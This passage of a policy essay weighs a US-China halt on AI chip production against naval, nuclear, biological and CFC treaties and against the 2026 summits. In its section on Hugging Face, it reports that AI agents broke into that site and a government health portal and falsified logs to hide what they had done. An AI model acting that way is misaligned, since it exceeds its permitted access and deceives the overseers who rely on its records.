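No inspectors checked the shipyards, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Small breaches of the tonnage limits were harder to detect, but they mattered less. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit armies and air forces in the same period. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a treaty would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few weapons it had.

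The powers extended the holiday until 1936, but competition moved to ships that the treaty did not cap in number, especially cruisers. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. It began the giant battleship Yamato in 1937, built it behind screens, and kept American intelligence from learning its true size for most of the Second World War. The holiday saved a great deal of money for more than a decade. It ended because Japan's ambitions had changed and its leaders would no longer accept second place.

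Fabs, like battleships, are huge, expensive and slow to build, so outsiders would probably notice a new one. But they could not tell from outside whether it was making phone processors or AI chips. Developers stuck with their existing chips would also put more effort into better algorithms, much as navies turned to cruisers once battleships were limited. And rivals could wear down a leading battleship fleet's advantage over years, whereas a national leader who expects superintelligence to be decisive may think one successful violation would end the contest.

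### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," as Williams (2005) recalls in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with uranium mining, and send inspectors into every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

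BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* finds that when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in upheaval, governments may adopt proposals that would usually seem naive. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the history of 1944 to 1951 that support for radical schemes of control can be "tenuous and cynical". Governments may back a plan because it makes them look peaceful, or because they expect the other side to reject it.

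An earlier American report, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, and each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviets proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards.

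Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that negotiations lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and that the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

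The two-state game helps to explain the failure. Each government mainly feared a bomb in the other's hands. Neither thought that it would probably destroy itself by building one, so p was low while W was high, and they remained in a prisoner's dilemma. The scientists had briefly considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed the builders too. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The scientists calculated that the chance was extremely small and went ahead. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so leaders would have to act on estimates that their rivals might not share.

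Even governments that share a fear will compete over terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a trade-off between the benefits of cooperation and each side's desire for the best position. Baruch's plan would have left the United States with the only bombs until the last stage. A chip halt would leave the United States with most of the world's AI computing power, and that advantage might last longer than its nuclear one would have. China might demand, as the Soviet Union did, that the leader disarm first.

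The countries that control the machines for making the best chips have more time to negotiate than countries had with the bomb, because China has so far failed to reproduce those machines. In 1946 each power could find uranium and build its own plants, and the Soviet Union needed only four years from the end of the war to build a bomb.

### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to war. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

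The agreements that followed were modest. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, at first a teleprinter link, so that their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis. In August they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People were also worried about radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk and children's teeth.

The negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests as well, but distinguishing small underground explosions from earthquakes seemed to require site visits. The Americans asked for about seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the powers left underground tests out of the ban. They could detect tests elsewhere from a distance with aircraft, instruments and satellites.

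The 1963 treaty is still in force, and it greatly reduced fallout. But the signatories kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold by the mid-1980s. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Extreme fear led the superpowers to make accidents less likely, but neither gave up weapons it valued.

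Fear alone did not lead the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missiles. They agreed to do so after monitoring technology improved. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of the 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers partly to the lack of reliable monitoring. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries agreed to the limits known as SALT I. Satellites would be less useful for monitoring a halt to chipmaking, because they can spot a large data centre or a new fab but not the circuits on a chip.

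An AI crisis could have similar results. The two governments might take the easy step of setting up a channel for reporting incidents and leave chip production alone.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of rivals restraining themselves when they recognise a common danger, though Abraham and colleagues cite it as one. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

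Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly running one too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections, its restraint did nothing to reassure the Soviets. A leading-edge fab is much harder to hide than a biological laboratory, so secret production would be harder under a chip halt. Hidden stocks of existing chips would be a closer parallel to the Soviet programme.

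The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative American think tank, sees a more basic problem than monitoring. It argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay could be fatal if a rival were secretly training a superintelligence. But before Russia's violation, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, so hostile states do sometimes give up weapons they care about.

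### Phasing out CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of countries agreeing to stop making an industrial product. The product was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments feared millions of extra cases of skin cancer.

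At first, industrial countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. They later agreed to a complete phase-out and moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined. MIRI's draft agreement would create the same incentive by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. The pressure could be greater, since advanced chips are much harder to make than CFCs.

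Governments reported their own production, but scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

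The episode is encouraging because other countries detected the cheating and China stopped it without a confrontation. But the discovery took about six years, and it relied on traces in the atmosphere, which AI chips don't leave. If scientists had needed to find the factories first, the cheating would probably have lasted longer.

The bigger difference is that governments had little to gain by cheating on CFCs. A company could save money with illegal CFC-11, but no government could use it to dominate another. The chemical industry had substitutes, and the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if the United States acted alone. In terms of the two-state game, W was close to zero and each country suffered from its own emissions, so a country often did best to halt even if the other carried on. AI chips have no adequate substitute, and their users expect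 large profits and military power from them.

### Why fear produced such different agreements

The amount of fear explains little about how much governments agreed to in these cases. Fear was probably greatest in 1962, but the governments agreed only to a teleprinter link and a partial test ban. It was much milder in 1922, when governments agreed to stop building battleships, and in 1987, when they agreed to cut CFC production. The successful agreements covered things rivals could observe without many intrusive inspections, and cheating would have brought only a slow or limited advantage. The cases are few and fear was never the only motive, but the pattern fits both the two-state game and Coe and Vaynman's theory.

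Chip fabs are nearly as conspicuous as shipyards, and the supply chain gives members of an agreement more power over outsiders than the Montreal Protocol did. But advanced AI could be a larger prize than a nuclear monopoly. Each government would have to fear that its own success would be dangerous, which was not the case with nuclear weapons in 1946 or 1962. If governments did fear this, they would have less to gain from cheating, and a chip halt would begin to look more like the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs.

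History also suggests that rivals would be more likely to accept a temporary halt that leaves them with unequal stocks, gives concessions to the weaker side and bans trade with outsiders. Governments have accepted each of these terms before, but they have been less willing to give up an advantage first and trust that verification will follow.

Time might be the main difficulty. The Washington conference took less than three months, but its treaty needed no inspectors. The INF treaty did need them, and its negotiations took about seven years, with interruptions, and succeeded only after a change of Soviet leader. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators had been working on one since the 1950s. A chip halt would need at least some inspection inside fabs, so if governments began designing it only after a frightening accident, the alarm could easily fade before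 they finished.

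## What alarm over AI has produced between Washington and Beijing

After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline but kept building missiles. Washington and Beijing have responded to AI in much the same way. Since 2023, alarm has led them to hold talks, plan an emergency channel and say that humans should stay in control, but neither government has announced any limit on making chips. The alarm was milder than in 1962 and mostly concerned hacking and accidents, so this period is better evidence of how the two governments act when moderately worried than of how they would act if desperately afraid.

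### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister came to Woodside, near San Francisco, for the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that they seemed serious about setting up an emergency line. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the paper that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.

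Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. He thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks Chinese leaders found talk of losing control abstract because they cared more about using AI across their economy than about building a machine that could do any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in such a machine. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because its leaders chose to be.

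A frightening demonstration could change Chinese leaders' minds if they did not believe in the danger, but if they suspected a trap, the terms of an agreement would matter more. They may also have been bargaining, in which case China could ask for more the more alarmed the Americans appeared. In earlier negotiations, such as those over trade, Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

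In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says only that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow an army to use AI to interpret warnings of an attack. Neither government gave up much, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles.

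Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal" and advised the incoming Trump team to build on it, but he said they did not seem particularly interested. The two governments held no official dialogue on AI for well over a year afterwards.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials and companies saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could threaten banks, hospitals and government databases. The Treasury began working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their security weaknesses, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

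The White House changed course within weeks. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel, and they told the Los Angeles Times that the reason was alarm in both capitals over the Mythos model. This is the clearest case since 2023 of alarm causing diplomacy, because the administration had ignored the subject before Mythos.

The alarm in China was partly fear of losing the AI race, which is a reason to want more chips. Remler says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they may never catch up.

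After the summit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. Their shared worry is misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two governments can fight such misuse together while both keep building better models. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, saw no major breakthrough on science and technology.

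Each side also saw the other's willingness to talk as a sign of who was winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the two countries would discuss AI if China were ahead, and that Washington would roll out American practices and values to the world. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. If asking for talks looks like weakness, a frightened government has a reason to hide its fear, which makes it harder for two frightened governments to recognise that they share it.

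### Hugging Face and Amodei's essay

The alarm in July came from an accident during a safety exercise, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

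The attack was much closer to the danger that the Chinese delegation had called academic in Geneva, but it probably did not start the diplomacy that followed. The two governments had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and American officials had been considering an emergency channel before that. By 21 July they were planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The attack may have made the channel seem more urgent and given negotiators an example of what it was for.

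The American AI industry reacted more strongly than either government. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September essay, called for a slowdown no longer than the democracies' lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them during a longer one. By Sacks's estimate of the lead, that would allow six to nine months in total. Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible, so he asked for the chip controls that Chinese state media attacked.

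In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Evaluations had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones for a year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. Qian attributes this to an anxiety about China that benchmark results cannot relieve, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

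This is a fair criticism of the politics around the essay, but it applies less well to Amodei's own rule, under which even a small lead allows a small slowdown. The more serious problem is that his method of gaining time makes China less likely to cooperate, and a ten-year halt, unlike a slowdown of a few months, needs Beijing's consent.

### The September dialogue

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the two countries had nearly swapped the positions they took in Geneva. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi may have become more worried about AI. He also had less to lose, since a country that is behind benefits when the leading country accepts restrictions.

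The US and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. The texts match closely, except that the White House, using Trump's term, calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

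Neither government explained the channel's purpose in detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both presidents.

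Triolo also said that before the channel could work, each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would need technical staff to judge which incidents had crossed it.

All this demands far less than a production halt. Each government would decide what to disclose, nobody would inspect anything, and the companies could keep training models. The channel could still be useful during a halt, because a government that noticed something suspicious could ask about it before assuming a violation.

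### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the next summit to result in the two sides exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries, in remarks reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

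The emergency mechanism was still not working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Meanwhile, Washington was competing harder over chips. In the days before the summit, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains.

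Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 understanding, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons.

The agreement is also very loose. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. Yet the two leaders met Vladimir Putin the same day and issued a written joint declaration with him that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must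 stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Nobody has explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might need to approve only the overall operation, leaving individual strikes to machines, or might have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

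Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why the two leaders could reach it. They had discussed how armies should use AI, which does not restrict how powerful the AI becomes or how many chips go into it. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead".

Trump seemed more open to regulation after the trip. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A production halt would not meet that condition, since even Itay Knaan Harpaz, who advocates one, thinks it would cost trillions. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

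By early December the two governments had reported nothing further on AI, but their armed forces were talking more often. Officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft, and defence officials had held two days of talks in Washington on crisis communications. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American administration had slowed it. If a memorandum on accidents is this difficult, an agreement to inspect fabs would take much longer. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami later in December, for the fourth time that year.

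### Calls for a pause in Congress

Some American lawmakers want far more than their government has sought from Beijing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had written safety rules. A new cabinet-level agency would oversee the technology, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

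The calls grew louder after 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of machines far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Sanders asked the new Democratic majority to do the same and to impose a national moratorium on data centres. He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%.

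In the two-state game, a leader who believed Hinton's range and thought extinction ten times as bad as victory was good would want to stop if China stopped too. But the politicians who cite the estimate do not conduct American diplomacy. Trump has two years left in office and would very probably veto such a bill, and Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber.

The lawmakers are also targeting AI developers and data centres, so fabs in Taiwan could keep producing chips for customers elsewhere. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause, goes further on diplomacy than most of them. He criticised Wang for proposing no real remedy and called for the United States to immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate an international deal with China.

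An American law that imposed a pause on OpenAI and Anthropic could still influence Beijing, because it would largely meet the condition for talks set by the social media account linked to Chinese state media. But the United States would be taking a risk by restraining itself before it knew what China would do.

### A first step or the ceiling

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may have been close to the most the relationship allows. America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to keep going. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year, but he said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that he saw no sign it would change America's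 choice to compete.

Sisson is more hopeful. She expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risk the most realistic goal for now. McGuire also sees some value in dialogue, which could help both governments understand the dangers and build confidence. At the start of 2026 the Trump administration had no official dialogue with China on AI, but by November the two presidents were discussing it in person.

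The 1963 hotline fits either view, since limits on missiles did follow, but only nine years later and for other reasons. The Peru understanding was also meant to be a first step, but nothing followed until Mythos alarmed people again. This suggests that officials need either a new scare or a standing institution to keep such talks going.

More evidence supports McGuire's view on chip production. Each agreement so far has left both countries free to build whatever AI they like, and Washington tightened its chip controls on China the same week the presidents met in Shenzhen. More alarm of the same kind would probably produce better warning systems and stricter export controls, but would not necessarily bring a halt closer.

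Neither government has yet acted as though its own AI projects might destroy it. If leaders came to believe that, they might accept terms they would now reject. The incident channel could give an early sign of whether they would trust each other enough to carry out those terms. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would have to admit something embarrassing to report it, and perhaps reveal how the agents worked. A government unwilling to report such an incident is unlikely to let the other side's inspectors into its fabs.

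## Who would have to sign and what they would lose

Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other enough to admit inspectors, most of the plants they would want to inspect are in Taiwan and South Korea. The machines and materials used in those plants come largely from the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. After the September summit, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) noted that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not part of the conversation.

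Washington could stop a lot of production without asking the chipmaking states. Four American companies buy nearly all the world's HBM, so a law forbidding them to order AI chips would leave the factories with few customers for those chips. But the factories could still make them, and a designer in another country could start placing orders. To prevent that, Washington would need the chipmaking states to agree or would have to threaten to cut them off from the American technology their fabs depend on. How hard they resisted would depend partly on how much money AI brings them.

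### What the chipmakers earn from AI

AI accelerators, TSMC's name for the main AI chips, brought in a "high-teens percent" of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is roughly $22 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its total revenue to grow 44% in 2026. That would bring it to about $176 billion.

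AI's share of that is probably between a fifth and two-fifths. In January C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by 55% to 60% a year, which would give about $35 billion for 2026. In July he told investors on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected stronger growth. A high estimate is nearly $70 billion, which assumes that accelerators account for all of this year's growth in high-performance computing, a broader category that also includes ordinary data-centre processors.

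Closing leading-edge lines would cost TSMC roughly two to four times as much as stopping only AI chips. Seven-nanometre and newer processes brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Phone chips accounted for 21% of total revenue.

After a halt to AI chips, TSMC could replace some of the lost orders. It already moves capacity between its seven-, five- and three-nanometre processes. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer devices. Without AI's demand for parts, phones and computers would get cheaper and people would probably buy more of them. Those extra sales are unlikely to use all the capacity freed by the halt, though. TSMC plans to spend at least $60 billion in 2026, mostly on advanced processes, and is building 13 leading-edge and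 packaging plants in Taiwan. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

South Korea may have more to lose than Taiwan in the short run. In October, Samsung forecast a quarterly operating profit of more than 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), nearly nine times its profit a year earlier (The Standard, *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*, 2026). TSMC's operating profit in the same quarter was about $27 billion.

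Much of Samsung's profit comes from a memory shortage that AI created. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cite a forecast that data centres will account for 70% of memory demand in 2026. They write that prices rose about 90% in the first quarter alone. A halt would end sales of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips and relieve the shortage, so Samsung and SK Hynix would also earn less on the memory in phones and laptops. Their customers would gain much of what the two companies lost, through lower prices.

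The Netherlands would lose less at first, because ASML's machines also print phone and computer chips. The larger risk is probably that Washington could use its veto under MIRI's draft agreement to block equipment sales to China. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, compared with about 16% from the United States.

The Dutch have also seen the risks for a small country caught between the two powers. In 2025, partly because of American pressure, their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China retaliated, and the disruption shut down Honda facilities as far away as Mexico. Benson and Linafelter add that further export controls would require legislation in both the Netherlands and Japan, which would be slow.

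Japan's wafers and photoresist are used to make every kind of chip, so a halt to AI chips would cost its suppliers only part of their sales. But TSMC plans to build a three-nanometre fab in Japan, and the Japanese government would not want to lose it. Germany would probably lose least, because TSMC's Dresden plant will serve carmakers and industrial companies, and Zeiss's optics help print many kinds of chip. German consent would still matter, since ASML could not build EUV machines without Zeiss.

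American losses would be uneven. Nvidia would lose its main product. The largest data-centre companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026 by the September summit, according to The Brussels Times. They would still owe that money and would have no new AI chips for the data centres they were building. But customers would pay more to use the chips these companies already owned, because chips would be scarce.

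American companies own about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, so a large part of this gain would stay in the United States. Taiwan and South Korea earn their money from new chips and would get almost none of it. Their governments could reasonably ask for a share.

### Buying the companies out

Krueger proposes that governments compensate the companies they close and pay a premium for unaccounted-for chips. The cost would depend on what they agreed to buy. Buying 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, though many of the chips are old and would sell for less. TSMC was worth $2.1 trillion in October, according to The Standard, and Nvidia had reached $5.3 trillion, so buying both would cost more than $7 trillion. Replacing only TSMC's profit on AI chips would cost much less, perhaps $20 billion to $40 billion a year at its recent margins.

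Share prices reflect an expectation that AI will keep growing for years. A government convinced that this growth would end in extinction could argue that the expected profits would never have arrived, and offer to repay only what the companies had spent on their factories. Shareholders and less convinced governments would object. Prices would also collapse once investors believed a halt was coming, so governments would need to agree on a compensation formula before announcing anything.

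Paying a premium for missing chips would probably bring in chips from smugglers and small owners. A generous buyback normally encourages people to make more of the product, but nobody could legally do so during a production halt. The premium would not tempt a government that wanted a secret cluster, because the chips would be worth more to it than the money.

The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries give up CFCs, but most of the money in a chip fund would go to rich companies in rich countries. American voters might not want to pay Samsung's shareholders. Money also could not settle Taiwan's main concern, its survival.

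### Taiwan's silicon shield

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe the island's chip factories help deter an attack, an argument known as the "silicon shield". China buys huge numbers of Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war. The United States and its allies depend on the same factories, which gives them a reason to defend the island.

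Dismantling the fabs would remove this protection. Stopping only AI chips would leave TSMC with most of its revenue, and the world would still need Taiwan's chips for phones and computers. But Taiwan's government might fear that Americans would be less willing to fight for phone chips than for AI. TSMC's expansion in Arizona already raises a similar fear.

But AI chips may be the weakest part of the shield. American rules already keep the best ones out of China, so Beijing would lose few of them in a war. If Chinese leaders believed that Taiwanese chips were about to give the United States a decisive superintelligence, they would have a reason to attack or blockade the island. Damage to the fabs would not deter them, because they would want to stop the fabs anyway. A verified halt would remove that motive. The fabs may therefore protect Taiwan while Beijing is only moderately worried about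 AI, but endanger it if Beijing becomes desperate.

Washington would instead fear that China might accept a halt, wait until other countries depended less on Taiwan, and then invade it. China could not run Taiwan's fabs for long without ASML's parts and engineers, but it would capture many of the people who know how to make advanced chips.

Beijing would also worry about Taiwan's status. The United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971, and few countries now have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so Taiwan cannot join most treaties. China would refuse to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as an equal state. Yet an agreement that did not cover the island would leave out most leading-edge chip fabrication.

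Diplomats have found ways to include Taiwan in international arrangements without recognizing it as a state. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, but the agency's inspectors continued to visit its nuclear plants. Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's limits without being a party to it, and it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". A chip agreement could use a similar arrangement, although Taiwan would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into TSMC's fabs, where they could learn industrial secrets and the layout of possible military targets.

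The United States could also pressure Taiwan. In 1988 it made Taiwan end a secret nuclear weapons programme after a Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence. Taiwan still depends on American protection, so pressure might work again. Taiwan would be more willing to agree if the United States offered more weapons or a firmer promise of defence in return, but China would strongly object to either and might then refuse to sign.

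### What China would want in return

A freeze would preserve the American lead in installed chips when many Chinese people expect their country to catch up. The Brussels Times argues that Chinese models are closing the gap. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, and it may be able to connect new data centres to the grid without a political fight. A freeze now would hold China back just as these advantages were becoming clear.

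A production halt would change this calculation, because extra electricity is of little use without chips to power. China's interest in a halt would depend on how it expected the balance of chips to change. By MUFG's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. Freezing that ratio would benefit China if it otherwise expected the ratio to rise to eight to one, but not if it expected a fall to three to one. In that case, a freeze would be a sacrifice that only fear of AI could justify.

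Chinese officials also know how the Cold War ended. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the policy advocate Mark Beall recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

The United States could improve the terms by retiring some of its installed chips, but the cuts would be large if China kept all of its own.

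| American to Chinese computing power | Share of American chips to retire |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1, as now | None |
| 3 to 1 | 40% |
| 5 to 3, the American-Japanese ratio for battleships in 1922 | 67% |
| 1 to 1 | 80% |

American companies would fight even the 40% cut, especially once a halt had made their chips more valuable. An easier concession would be possible under the hardwired pause, because factories could send China a larger share of the new inference-only chips. These would help China's economy without doing much to help it train a superintelligence.

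### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also argue that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, an exchange they call "trade throttling for pacing". They write about slowing AI development, but a government could use the same threat to try to stop chipmaking.

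The threat would work only if throttling hurt China more than signing would, and if Beijing believed that Washington would carry it out and would stop once China signed.

Washington would have little leverage if it threatened to withhold Nvidia's chips. The company's share of China's advanced-chip market had fallen from around 95% to almost nothing by October 2025, according to its chief executive, and Beijing later told Chinese firms to pause orders for the chips that Washington had agreed to sell. A threat to withhold chipmaking equipment is more promising, since China's own lithography industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to Benson and Linafelter. But many of the machines China needs come from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would have to persuade its allies to join the threat and accept the retaliation.

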